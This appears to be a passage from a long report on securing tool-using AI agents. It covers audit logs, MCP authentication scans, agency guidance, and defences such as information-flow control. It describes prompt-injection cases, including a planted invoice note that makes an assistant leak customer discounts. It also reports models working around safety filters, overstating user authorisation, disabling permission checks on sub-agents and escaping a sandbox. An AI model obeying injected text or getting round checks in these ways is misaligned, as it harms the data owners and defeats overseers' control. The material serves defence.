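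Software therefore has to do most of the reviewing. It can easily flag refused calls, new tools, unusually large results and calls at odd hours. In the Monday run, the refused post to the contractors' channel should trigger an alert, even though it did no harm, because something made the assistant attempt it. Checks on content are slower. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* finds that most of the added delay comes from scanning content and asking another model for a judgement, while plain logging adds little.

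The intruder in the Salesloft breach exported Cloudflare's support cases in under four minutes, so even a prompt alert may come too late. A log that someone reads the next morning can only help establish what the intruder took. To prevent the loss, a company needs a check before the call runs.

### What the log itself exposes

Recording the full results makes an investigation possible, but it also puts a second copy of the accounts in the log. The log would contain customers' names, debts and payment references, along with everything employees asked the assistant. An intruder who couldn't get into the accounting system might find the same data in the log, which more people may be able to access.

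*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) recommends storing hashes by default, encrypting detailed records and giving auditors different access from the staff who run the system. If the company still has a document, it can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the agent read. But it can't recover a hidden instruction from the hash alone. Hashes also give little protection to short values such as phone numbers, because someone can hash every possible number and compare the results.

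*aiAuthZ* lets a company keep detailed records and delete the details later. It encrypts the content of each call and computes the chain from hashes of that content. After the retention period, the company erases the encrypted content but keeps the rest of the entry, so the chain still verifies and the decision remains on record. For instance, the company could keep full results for 90 days and decisions for several years, subject to any legal duty to keep logs. If a hidden instruction came to light in the fourth month, the company would be unable to trace it because the full results would be gone.

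*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs with AI agents, always collects usage figures but stores prompts and tool arguments only for users who have agreed. If it can't read the setting, it assumes the user has not agreed. This suits a research service that wants to learn from its users, but it would be a poor audit log for a finance department, because an employee who planned to misuse the assistant could decline to have their prompts and tool arguments stored.

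Detailed logs also let managers monitor staff. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that companies may treat more logging as a substitute for accountability, even when nobody gains the power to intervene or put things right. A customer whose details the assistant has leaked usually can't see the log and might not understand it. The log helps that customer only if the company gives someone the job of using it to answer complaints and the authority to correct the harm.

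If a company has an AI model review its logs, malicious text recorded in them can mislead that model too. The payment reference that misled the invoice assistant, for example, is now in the text the reviewer reads. Anthropic's staff faced the same risk after an internal exercise, when they shared a working malicious prompt in Slack to discuss it and someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. They added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

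## What do governments and standards bodies ask for, and what do deployed systems do?

The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs for some AI systems, but not before December 2027. Security agencies and standards bodies have also published guidance on agents and MCP, but it is not legally binding. There is less evidence of what companies do, and the best-known figures come from scans of the public internet rather than from inside companies.

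### What the law will require

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market, and check how it operates.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use, so the Act would cover an agent that scores CVs. It probably wouldn't cover the invoice assistant, because the assistant only summarises what customers owe. If the company also used the assistant to assess individuals' creditworthiness, it would probably be high-risk.

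The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different rule. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

A company can become a provider without building a model. If it starts using a general-purpose assistant to screen applicants, it may have changed the system's intended purpose enough to take on the provider's duties, including the duty to build in logging. It would then need to know what its supplier records and for how long. OpenClaw's 24-hour runtime logs, for instance, would not meet the six-month minimum.

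The Act is less specific about what the logs contain. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't explicitly require logs to include every tool call, its arguments or the approval behind it.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the start date for listed uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until the rules apply, there can be no record of how well companies comply with them.

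### What six security agencies advise

The broadest advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote. Its strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That would arguably rule out the invoice assistant, since it reads the company's accounts. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. For a fixed weekly summary, a conventional program would fit this advice better than an agent.

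Companies that deploy AI agents should give each agent only the access its task needs and check its identity and permissions at every request. They should withdraw any extra rights granted for part of a job as soon as that part is finished. Each agent should have its own identity and keys. Companies should keep a register of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents that are running.

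The agencies want companies to log tool use and results in a form people can read. They say agents should have no write access to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs. They also recommend replacing long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is done. This limits the damage from a leak, but it is not credential isolation, because an agent can still hold a short-lived credential.

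The agencies illustrate the risks with a hypothetical procurement agent. A company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when deploying the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits enough access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the calls, which delays detection. Checking permissions at every request would help only if the permissions were also narrow.

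The guidance contains dozens of practices but no figures on how well any of them works. The agencies acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". A company with a small security team also gets little help in deciding which practices to adopt first.

### What the NSA advises about MCP

The US National Security Agency (NSA), one of the six, published separate advice on the protocol on 20 May 2026. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends logging every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. This is close to the record an investigator would need.

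The NSA also wants companies to restrict what each tool can reach, filter outgoing connections, and keep an inventory of agents and tools with their versions and known security problems. It recommends regularly scanning the company's network for MCP servers that nobody approved or that lack a login. For private data, it prefers servers that the company runs itself.

Much of the document criticises MCP. Authorization is optional, and implementers decide how to handle the refresh, revocation and reuse of tokens. Audit logging is also up to them, and many record very little. An approved server can often gain new abilities without further approval. The NSA cites research on a GitHub connection that had access to all of a user's public and private repositories. A malicious tool could use that access to copy private material into a public repository.

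The NSA is also cautious about gateways. It describes security proxies that understand MCP as limited and still maturing, and advises care when using them with sensitive data. This caution helps balance the claims of companies that sell gateways. The NSA document makes no recommendation about keeping credentials away from the model.

Some of the NSA's criticism of MCP is now out of date, because the July revision came ten weeks later and removed protocol sessions. This partly addresses the NSA's concern about session hijacking. The NSA also objects that MCP has servers make requests of clients, which reverses the usual pattern. The clearest example was Sampling, which let a server use the client's model, but the maintainers have since deprecated it. The criticisms about authorization and audit records still apply.

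### What NIST and OWASP have produced so far

NIST has mostly asked questions. In its concept paper on agent identity, Booth and colleagues asked, among other things, how companies should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a description of a November 2026 conference session. That description still lists the resulting project as "planned".

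A project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, would demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents. Its page is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The centre has released a summary of the comments it received and is taking more on a rolling basis. NIST therefore has no requirements for agent identity that companies can follow yet.

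The NIST post *Back to the Future* is firmer, recommending that each agent have its own credentials, tied to the person or system operating it, and that its tokens be short-lived, narrowly scoped and valid for one recipient. Many agents run only briefly, but people often give them credentials that last much longer. The post also warns that keys often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs, a problem the audit found among the healthcare company's nine agents.

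NIST is sceptical about relying on people to approve an agent's actions. It compares the problem to an attack in which somebody floods an employee with login prompts until she accepts one. The six agencies want a person to approve every high-impact action. The two positions are compatible if such actions are rare. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands supports NIST's worry about frequent prompts.

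OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common web security risks, is preparing a similar list for MCP. The beta version of its *MCP Top 10* ranks mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets first, and the gradual growth of permissions second. Missing audit records are eighth, and "shadow" servers, which run without the company's approval, are ninth.

OWASP's list describes risks, so other organisations have started to translate it into controls. LatticeFlow, which sells tools for assessing AI systems, has written 30 of them. One is to store secrets in vaults and supply them only when a program runs. Microsoft rates its own Agent Governance Toolkit as covering the growth of permissions fully but exposed secrets only partly. This rating is not an audit, though a vendor has little reason to understate its coverage.

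### Which of the four measures each document asks for

| Document | Record of tool calls | Permissions a company can narrow and withdraw | Credential isolation | Common tool protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Automatic event logs, not specifically tool calls | People must be able to stop the system | Not specified | Not specified |
| Six-agency guidance | Yes | Yes | Partly: short-lived secrets | No |
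| NSA guidance on MCP | Yes | Narrow access; notes the lack of revocation rules | No | Assumes MCP but doesn't require it |
| NIST paper and post | Raised as a question | Narrow access; revocation raised as a question | Partly: warns against exposed keys | No |
| OWASP list | Lists missing records as a risk | Lists growing permissions as a risk | Lists exposed secrets as a risk | Assumes MCP |

The security guidance agrees most on keeping records and limiting access, which are old principles that apply to any software. It is weaker on credential isolation, even though suppliers already sell it. The agencies may assume that a company that protects its secrets properly will also keep them away from the model, but this isn't always true.

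None of these documents recommends that companies adopt a common tool protocol. This makes sense because a protocol makes controls easier to apply consistently but doesn't supply them. The NSA treats MCP as a source of new risks. A company could follow all of this advice using a few direct connections instead of MCP.

### What a scan of the public internet found

The largest measurement of MCP logins is the May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues. They looked for servers using FOFA and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected devices and services, then sent each candidate a standard MCP greeting and kept those that answered correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of the resulting servers by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server.

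| How callers prove their right to use the server | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Total | 7,973 | 100% |

The second row matters as much as the first, because fixed keys are the credentials that NIST advises companies to stop giving to agents.

The researchers then tested a much smaller group of 119 servers for flaws in how they used OAuth. They found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. In 114 servers, an unknown application could register any return address. In 81, the server did not properly enforce PKCE, the protection against stolen login codes that MCP requires clients to use. In 72, the consent page did not show where the login result would go. The researchers confirmed each flaw by hand, after rejecting 54 of their software's 379 alerts as false. They reported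 the flaws to the companies concerned and received nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Many of these flaws could let an attacker take over an account, but some are less serious. For example, the current rules recommend but don't require an extra warning on the consent page when the login result goes to a program on the user's own computer. A server that omits this warning counts as flawed, just as one that sends login codes to an attacker does.

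### How 7,973 servers became 119

The finding that every tested server had a flaw depends heavily on which servers the researchers could test.

| Stage | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Possible servers from the search engines | 28,715 |
| Live MCP servers | 7,973 |
| Servers that use OAuth | 2,428 |
| Servers that appear to let clients register themselves | 1,118 |
| Servers the researchers could test fully | 119 |

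The researchers tested only servers with dynamic client registration because the others required registering by hand. This left out 1,310 servers that use OAuth. Some of them probably register applications in advance, the method a company is most likely to use internally. Selecting for dynamic registration also makes it less surprising that nearly every tested server had a registration flaw.

Of the remaining 1,118, Zhou and colleagues removed 387 duplicates, 32 that turned out to need no login, and 7 that behaved abnormally. They could not test another 573, because the connection or the test failed for 207, 50 turned out not to support dynamic registration, and 316 had strict enterprise access controls.

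Those 316 servers are probably the closest in the sample to a company's internal systems, and they outnumber the servers in the final test by more than two to one. If none of them had a flaw, the share of flawed servers would fall from 100% in the final test to 27% across both groups. Some of the 316 probably had flaws, but there is no way to tell from the study how many.

The 40.55% figure is also a poor guide to internal systems, because search engines can't index a server reachable only from a company's own network. The count probably includes duplicates too, since more than a third of the 1,118 were copies or otherwise redundant. And it gives each of the many tests and demonstrations the same weight as a server that a thousand employees use every day.

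Internal servers could be safer than those in this sample, because an attacker has to get into the network first. They could also be less safe, because developers who trust the network may not require a login. The exposed customer database, which was meant for internal use, is one example.

### Why a later study reports 91.8%

A smaller study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, August 2026), seems to show a much worse situation. It reports that 91.8% of the 414 servers tested lacked OAuth. Padilla, an independent researcher, ran four scans in July and drew on eleven sources, including software registries, MCP server directories and search engines.

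| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Live servers found | 7,973 | 640 |
| Servers without OAuth | 69.55% of all live servers | 91.8% of the 414 tested |
| Servers that needed no credential | 40.55% of all live servers | 22.8% of 464 in one scan |
| Servers tested for flaws | 119 | 414 |
| Important exclusion | 316 behind enterprise access controls | Servers that answered with an authentication error |

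A server without OAuth may still require a fixed key, so the figure to compare with 91.8% is 69.55%, the sum of the first two rows in the earlier study. But servers that needed no credential at all made up a smaller share in Padilla's scan on 21 July (106 of 464) than in May.

The choice of servers probably explains much of the remaining difference. An MCP server that uses OAuth normally rejects a first request that has no token. Padilla excluded servers that responded with an authentication error, which removed many of those most likely to use OAuth. According to the paper's ethics statement, testing covered only servers with no authentication requirement. If so, a very high share without OAuth was almost inevitable. But elsewhere the paper describes some of the tested servers as using fixed tokens, so it isn't clear how strict the selection was.

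The two studies also found their servers in different places and at different times, so comparing them can't show whether security improved or declined between May and July. The discussion in Padilla's paper gives 91.8% as the rate of "unauthenticated" servers, which contradicts the paper's own figures.

The study's more useful findings include 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla verified by hand and reported. They show that real servers have serious flaws, but not how common those flaws are. The scans also found 687 tools that appeared to run commands on the server's machine without requiring a login. Padilla identified them largely from their names and descriptions, so some may do less than their labels suggest. One person did all the manual checking, and the error rates of the automated tests are unknown.

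Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. A company's connection to its accounting system should last longer than that, so this is another sign that public scans pick up many experiments. However, only nine of the 41 servers with the most serious risk rating disappeared. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the dangerous servers were not all brief experiments.

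Both studies measure only what an outsider can observe. A scan can show whether a server requires a login, but only evidence from inside the company can show whether it keeps a record of each tool call, how quickly it can revoke access, or whether the model can read its credentials.

### How Microsoft governs its own MCP servers

The staff who run Microsoft's internal IT and security have published one of the more detailed first-hand accounts. Their programme consists mainly of a gateway in front of remote servers, a review of each server before use, and a catalogue of every server.

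Suppose a team at Microsoft wanted to offer invoice search through a server. The server's owner would first declare its tools, the data it touches, how callers log in, and who is on call if it fails. Reviewers would check that the server's tokens were short-lived and that its code contained no credentials. They would connect to it as a client would, test it for hidden instructions, and confirm that it asked for consent before changing anything. After security, privacy and responsible AI reviews, the server would enter the catalogue with a named owner.

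After a server is approved, clients compare its tool descriptions with the approved version each time they connect. If a description has changed, the client blocks the call or pauses risky actions until somebody reviews the change. This works like pinning a tool's definition, and it addresses the NSA's concern about approved servers that gain new abilities without notice.

Microsoft's staff can also withdraw access in stages. They can block an agent's changes while still letting it read, slow down a client that makes too many calls, or use a kill switch at the client or the gateway. For the invoice assistant, a company could stop its messages while finance staff continue to search the accounts. Microsoft's staff rehearse these responses before an incident.

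It's hard to tell how much of the programme is in operation. Microsoft writes in one place that there are "no direct calls and no blind spots", but elsewhere only recommends that remote servers sit behind the gateway. It says every tool call carries an identifier that links its records, but it is still "working toward" end-to-end logging of tool calls and authorization decisions. Microsoft also describes automatic detection of unknown servers as a "goal state", in which the catalogue would combine signals from laptops, code repositories, programming tools and the gateway.

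Microsoft reports faster reviews, fewer unapproved servers and quicker resolution of incidents, but it gives no figures and sells several of the products it describes using. The account is good evidence of what a large software company thinks it needs, but weak evidence that the measures work. It also suggests that a complete inventory is hard to build, since two Microsoft departments are working on one and haven't finished.

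Microsoft also leaves sensitive content out of its logs by default and masks what it has to keep, which protects privacy but may leave investigators with less information.

### What a company can measure for itself

A company can run the NSA's suggested scan on its own network and compare the results with its inventory, rather than rely on public averages. If the scan finds 40 MCP servers and the inventory lists 31 of them, the other nine are running without the company's knowledge. The company can then count how many of the 40 require a login and how many of those accept a fixed key.

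A network scan will miss MCP servers that run on an employee's computer and communicate only with programs there. Padilla notes that these may be the majority of MCP servers. To find them, the company has to check the computers themselves, which is why Microsoft wants its inventory to include signals from laptops and programming tools.

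## What harm can an AI system still do when every call is permitted?

Even if the company has put all four measures in place, the invoice assistant can still leak confidential figures without making a forbidden call. In that setup, the assistant has two tools and one channel, its tokens stay in a vault, a gateway checks and records each call, and an administrator can revoke its access.

### A leak through the finance channel

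An outside bookkeeper who also works for one of the company's customers is a guest in the finance channel. That customer disputes an invoice and adds a note to it. The note contains a request, worded like the company's own bookkeeping instructions, to include every customer's discount in the weekly summary. On Monday the assistant searches for overdue invoices and receives the note and the discounts along with the amounts due. It follows the note and posts the discounts in the finance channel, where the bookkeeper can see the discounts given to the customer's competitors.

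| Measure | What happens when the assistant posts |
|---|---|
| Record of tool calls | The gateway logs two allowed calls and two successful results |
| Permissions | Rule 1 allows the search and rule 2 allows the post |
| Revocation | Nothing, until somebody notices the leak and cuts the assistant off |
| Credential isolation | The proxy adds the real messaging token, which stays secret |
| Common tool protocol | The client sends a valid request, as it would for any other model |

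The measures limit the damage. The assistant can't post the discounts in another channel or delete the invoices, and nobody gets a token to use later. But none of the measures prevents this post. Corvic's researchers, rating their own vault, still gave prompt injection 12 points out of 25.

The note could also do harm without containing an instruction. Kim and colleagues list malicious data as a separate kind of attack, in which the agent relies on a false value that someone has supplied. If the note falsely says the customer paid last week, the assistant may leave a real debt out of the summary. The same note might fool a person, though an experienced bookkeeper would probably check the bank account first.

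### Outsiders, models and users

The same post could have a different cause. The model might include the discounts unprompted because they seem relevant to a summary of debts. The employee might ask for them, whether or not they remember that the bookkeeper can read the channel. The gateway would log the same two calls in each case, so an investigator would need the employee's request and the full search results to tell the cases apart.

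Models sometimes exceed their instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes rare cases in the company's internal use where the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. In these cases it was trying to finish the user's task, and they made up less than 0.01% of the completions (model responses) that Anthropic monitored. A company whose agents produce 100,000 completions a day could still see up to ten such cases daily at that rate.

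Better models may not prevent harm from permitted calls. Anthropic finds that less capable models make more obvious errors, while more capable ones are better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

In a test by an outside partner, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Separately, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that don't behave as intended) from very low to low. It did so because recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

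An agent with open internet access could also create its own accounts and act under identities that the company never issued, because many websites let anyone sign up. The logins for those accounts wouldn't come from the company's vault, and the company would have no credential of its own to revoke. The invoice assistant can't do this because it can reach only two systems.

Users can also cause harm by accident. In the internal exercise where Claude sent out stored credentials in 24 of 25 runs, a researcher had tricked an employee into running a prompt that looked like routine work. Anthropic says its model-based defences had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. The company believes a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

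### How often do injected instructions work?

A success rate means little without the number of attempts, because an attacker who fails can try again. The security firm Gray Swan runs the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which it created with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and model developers. The benchmark's 37 scenarios are based on attacks from public competitions. An attack succeeds if it makes the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data or making an unintended payment.

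The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives indirect prompt injection results for four Claude models. The table adds older figures from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6 and from Anthropic for Opus 4.7 to show how quickly the rates have changed.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
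| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming | 1 | About 0.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming | 100, adaptive | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8 | IPI | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | IPI | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | IPI | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | IPI | 15 | 2.0% |

Only the last four rows are directly comparable. The same model can perform very differently in different settings. Opus 4.6, for example, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment without any safeguards. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, which is impressive but gives little evidence of how it would handle notes in an accounting system.

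In September 2026, Anthropic called Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on IPI, which implies an attack success rate below 2.0% if the benchmark hasn't changed. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. A company can see progress in such a comparison but can't work out from it how often attacks succeed.

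Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* disputes this favourable trend. It argues that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the system card reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. The IPI figures show Mythos 5 doing better than Opus 4.8, so whether Mythos 5 is an improvement depends on the test and the earlier model used for comparison.

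A safeguard can make an attack easier. When Anthropic's filters block a request to Fable 5.1, they can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept this arrangement for its prompt injection tests, and paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack ran on the older model. A company that has paid for the more robust model may therefore get the weaker one during an attack. This is another reason to record which model wrote each call.

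Products add further defences around the model. Anthropic checks tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction, and in Claude Code an attack must also get past auto mode.

How much protection does a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts give? If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be

1 − (1 − 0.02)^(1/15) ≈ 0.13%.

If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have about a 74% chance of at least one success. The true figure could be much lower, because a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist similar ones. But each attempt takes very little effort, and Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. The benchmark uses attacks by people who set out to break these models, whereas most customers aren't attacking anyone.

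### Why each extra connection adds risk

The invoice assistant has one obvious path for a leak, from the accounts to the channel, but an assistant with more connections has many more. If text from any of n servers can influence calls to each of the others, there are n(n − 1) paths, which means 2 for two servers, 20 for five and 56 for eight. Many will be harmless, but someone has to work out which.

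*Trivial Trojans* (2025) uses a weather server and a bank server to demonstrate the problem. The weather server has no access to the bank's data, but it can return text that leads the assistant to fetch the data and send it on. The user may have thought carefully about connecting the bank server but hardly at all about connecting the weather server.

Dhamsania reports that five connected servers produced an attack success rate of 78.3%, and credits the figure to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, with a link to another company's blog. The experiment behind it appears to be one by Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, which has the same number for the same arrangement. They tested three models and gave an attacker control of one server each time:

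| | One server | Two servers | Three servers | Five servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| Attacks that spread to another server's operations | Not applicable | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

The 78.3% figure applies when an attacker already controls one of the five servers, so it isn't the chance of an attack on a company with five ordinary servers. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now very old, and current models would probably resist many more of the attacks. The increase with each added server is more likely to hold for current models than the rates themselves.

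Maloyan and Namiot also blame MCP itself, since attacks in their tests succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP and 26.4% with direct connections. Their conclusion is doubtful, because direct connections normally put every tool's output into the same context too. The MCP figure also includes attacks through Sampling, a feature that had no equivalent in the direct connections and that the protocol's maintainers have since deprecated.

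A server may also behave safely when the company reviews it and become malicious later. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) tested six leading agents against servers that first behaved well and then began to change their responses, and found the agents substantially susceptible. Pinning a tool's definition wouldn't reveal this if the definition stayed the same. The paper's defence, SHIELD, monitors traffic for such changes. It reduced attacks that relied on deception, but when a server stopped providing its service, SHIELD could only detect the failure, not prevent it.

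If the assistant saves the customer's instruction to its memory, the software loads it again every Monday, even after somebody has deleted the note from the invoice. Anthropic expects this kind of attack to become more important as agents keep more information between sessions. It also warns that in teams of agents, one agent may treat another's summary as more trustworthy than the outside text it came from.

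### Limits on where data can go

One defence is to restrict where the agent can send anything. This works whether the cause is an attacker, the model or the user, which is why Anthropic relies on it for cases like the tricked employee. But the approved destinations have to be narrowly defined. In the Cowork case, the sandbox and the list of approved addresses both worked as intended, yet Claude uploaded a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account through an address that the product needed to function.

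Anthropic now treats approval of an address as permission to use every function available there. If the invoice assistant were approved to use the whole messaging service, it could use every channel and perhaps upload files and invite outsiders. Approving only one operation in one channel is much safer, but the assistant could still reach the bookkeeper in that channel.

OpenAI's Safe Url check is for cases where an attack has already caused the agent to try to send data from a conversation to a third party. According to Blockchain News, it either blocks the transmission or shows the user the exact data that would be sent and asks for confirmation. The user can then judge that specific data, which a bare request to allow a tool doesn't show.

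Anthropic doesn't report how many legitimate tasks its outbound limits block. Such limits should block almost none of the invoice assistant's tasks, since it needs only two destinations. They would block far more for an assistant that does research on unfamiliar websites.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

Another approach is to stop untrusted text from influencing what the agent does. The simplest version is an instruction to the model. Maloyan and Namiot told their models never to pass data between servers without the user's explicit confirmation, and the success rate of attacks across servers fell from 61.3% to 47.2%. Enforcing a separation in software worked better but prevented more legitimate work:

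| Flow of data between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User must approve | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Forbidding the flow blocked about a third of the tasks. It would also block the invoice summary, because that whole job is moving figures from one system to another.

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, allows data to move but prevents it from changing the plan. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The invoice job would work like this:

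1. A planning model reads the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the overdue invoices, adds them up and posts the result in the finance channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. If the program needs a fact from free text, such as a payment date in a note, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools.
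4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the company's policy before each call.

The customer's note can't add the discounts to the summary, because the model that writes the program never reads the note. The fourth step would also help if the employee or the planning model asked for the discounts. Let R(v) be the set of people who may read a value v. The interpreter allows a message containing the values v₁ to vₙ only if

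members of the channel ⊆ R(v₁) ∩ … ∩ R(vₙ).

If the bookkeeper may read the amounts due but not the discounts, the interpreter allows a message containing only the amounts. Adding one discount removes the bookkeeper from the set on the right, and the interpreter refuses the post. Rule 2 lacked this check. The check depends on accurate labels, though, and somebody in the company has to decide who may read what.

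On AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. That is a small loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But the guarantee covers only what the policies cover, so a false payment date in the note would still reach the summary. The design is also poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the untrusted text has to determine the plan.

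*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that handles more flexible jobs. The system uses similar labels but lets the planning model choose its next step as it goes, and hides untrusted text from the model where possible.

Ordinary code could give the invoice assistant much of this protection. The accounting server could return only the invoice number, customer, amount and due date, leaving out notes and discounts. Software could then insert those four fields into a fixed message template. The model could no longer mention that a customer is disputing a bill, and the company might not need a model for this job at all. Kim and colleagues describe the same trade-off more generally, in which making an agent more flexible creates more ways to attack it.

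### Approval before irreversible actions

Some actions should require a person's approval because nobody can undo them. A payment to a fraudster may be unrecoverable, and people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted. A company could let the assistant search freely and save drafts, but require approval before it posts to a channel that includes outsiders.

In Maloyan and Namiot's test, requiring approval for data flows between servers reduced completed tasks by 6.8 points, and nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded. People also stop reading approval prompts when they see many of them. Asking an employee to approve one finished summary a week is reasonable, provided she sees the full text and the list of people who can read it. She might well notice a column of discounts, but she is unlikely to notice a missing debt, because she would have to do the work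 she gave the assistant and check the accounts herself.

### How much should a company rely on the model?

Developers disagree about how much to rely on training to prevent harm. OpenAI calls alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended, "the primary lever" against misbehaviour by its models, with monitoring as an additional layer. It has added such monitoring to all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company, which takes significant computing power. The best argument for relying mainly on training is that rules can't anticipate everything. Few companies would think to forbid an agent from launching other agents with their permission checks switched off, and a model that wouldn't do this is safer than one that hasn't yet found a way to.

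Anthropic also trains its models to resist attacks, but advises companies to design fixed limits first, because any defence that depends on a model will sometimes fail, and fixed limits still apply when it does. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar position on prompt injection. Monitoring can fail too, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

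The case for fixed limits is stronger when a company can identify the harm in advance. For example, it can keep discounts out of a chat channel by giving the assistant an account that can't read them. This works whether the attempt to read them starts with an instruction in a note, the model itself or an employee's request. An assistant that handles varied requests needs wider access, so more depends on the model's judgement. If the company can't tolerate even one leak of a record, that assistant shouldn't have access to it.
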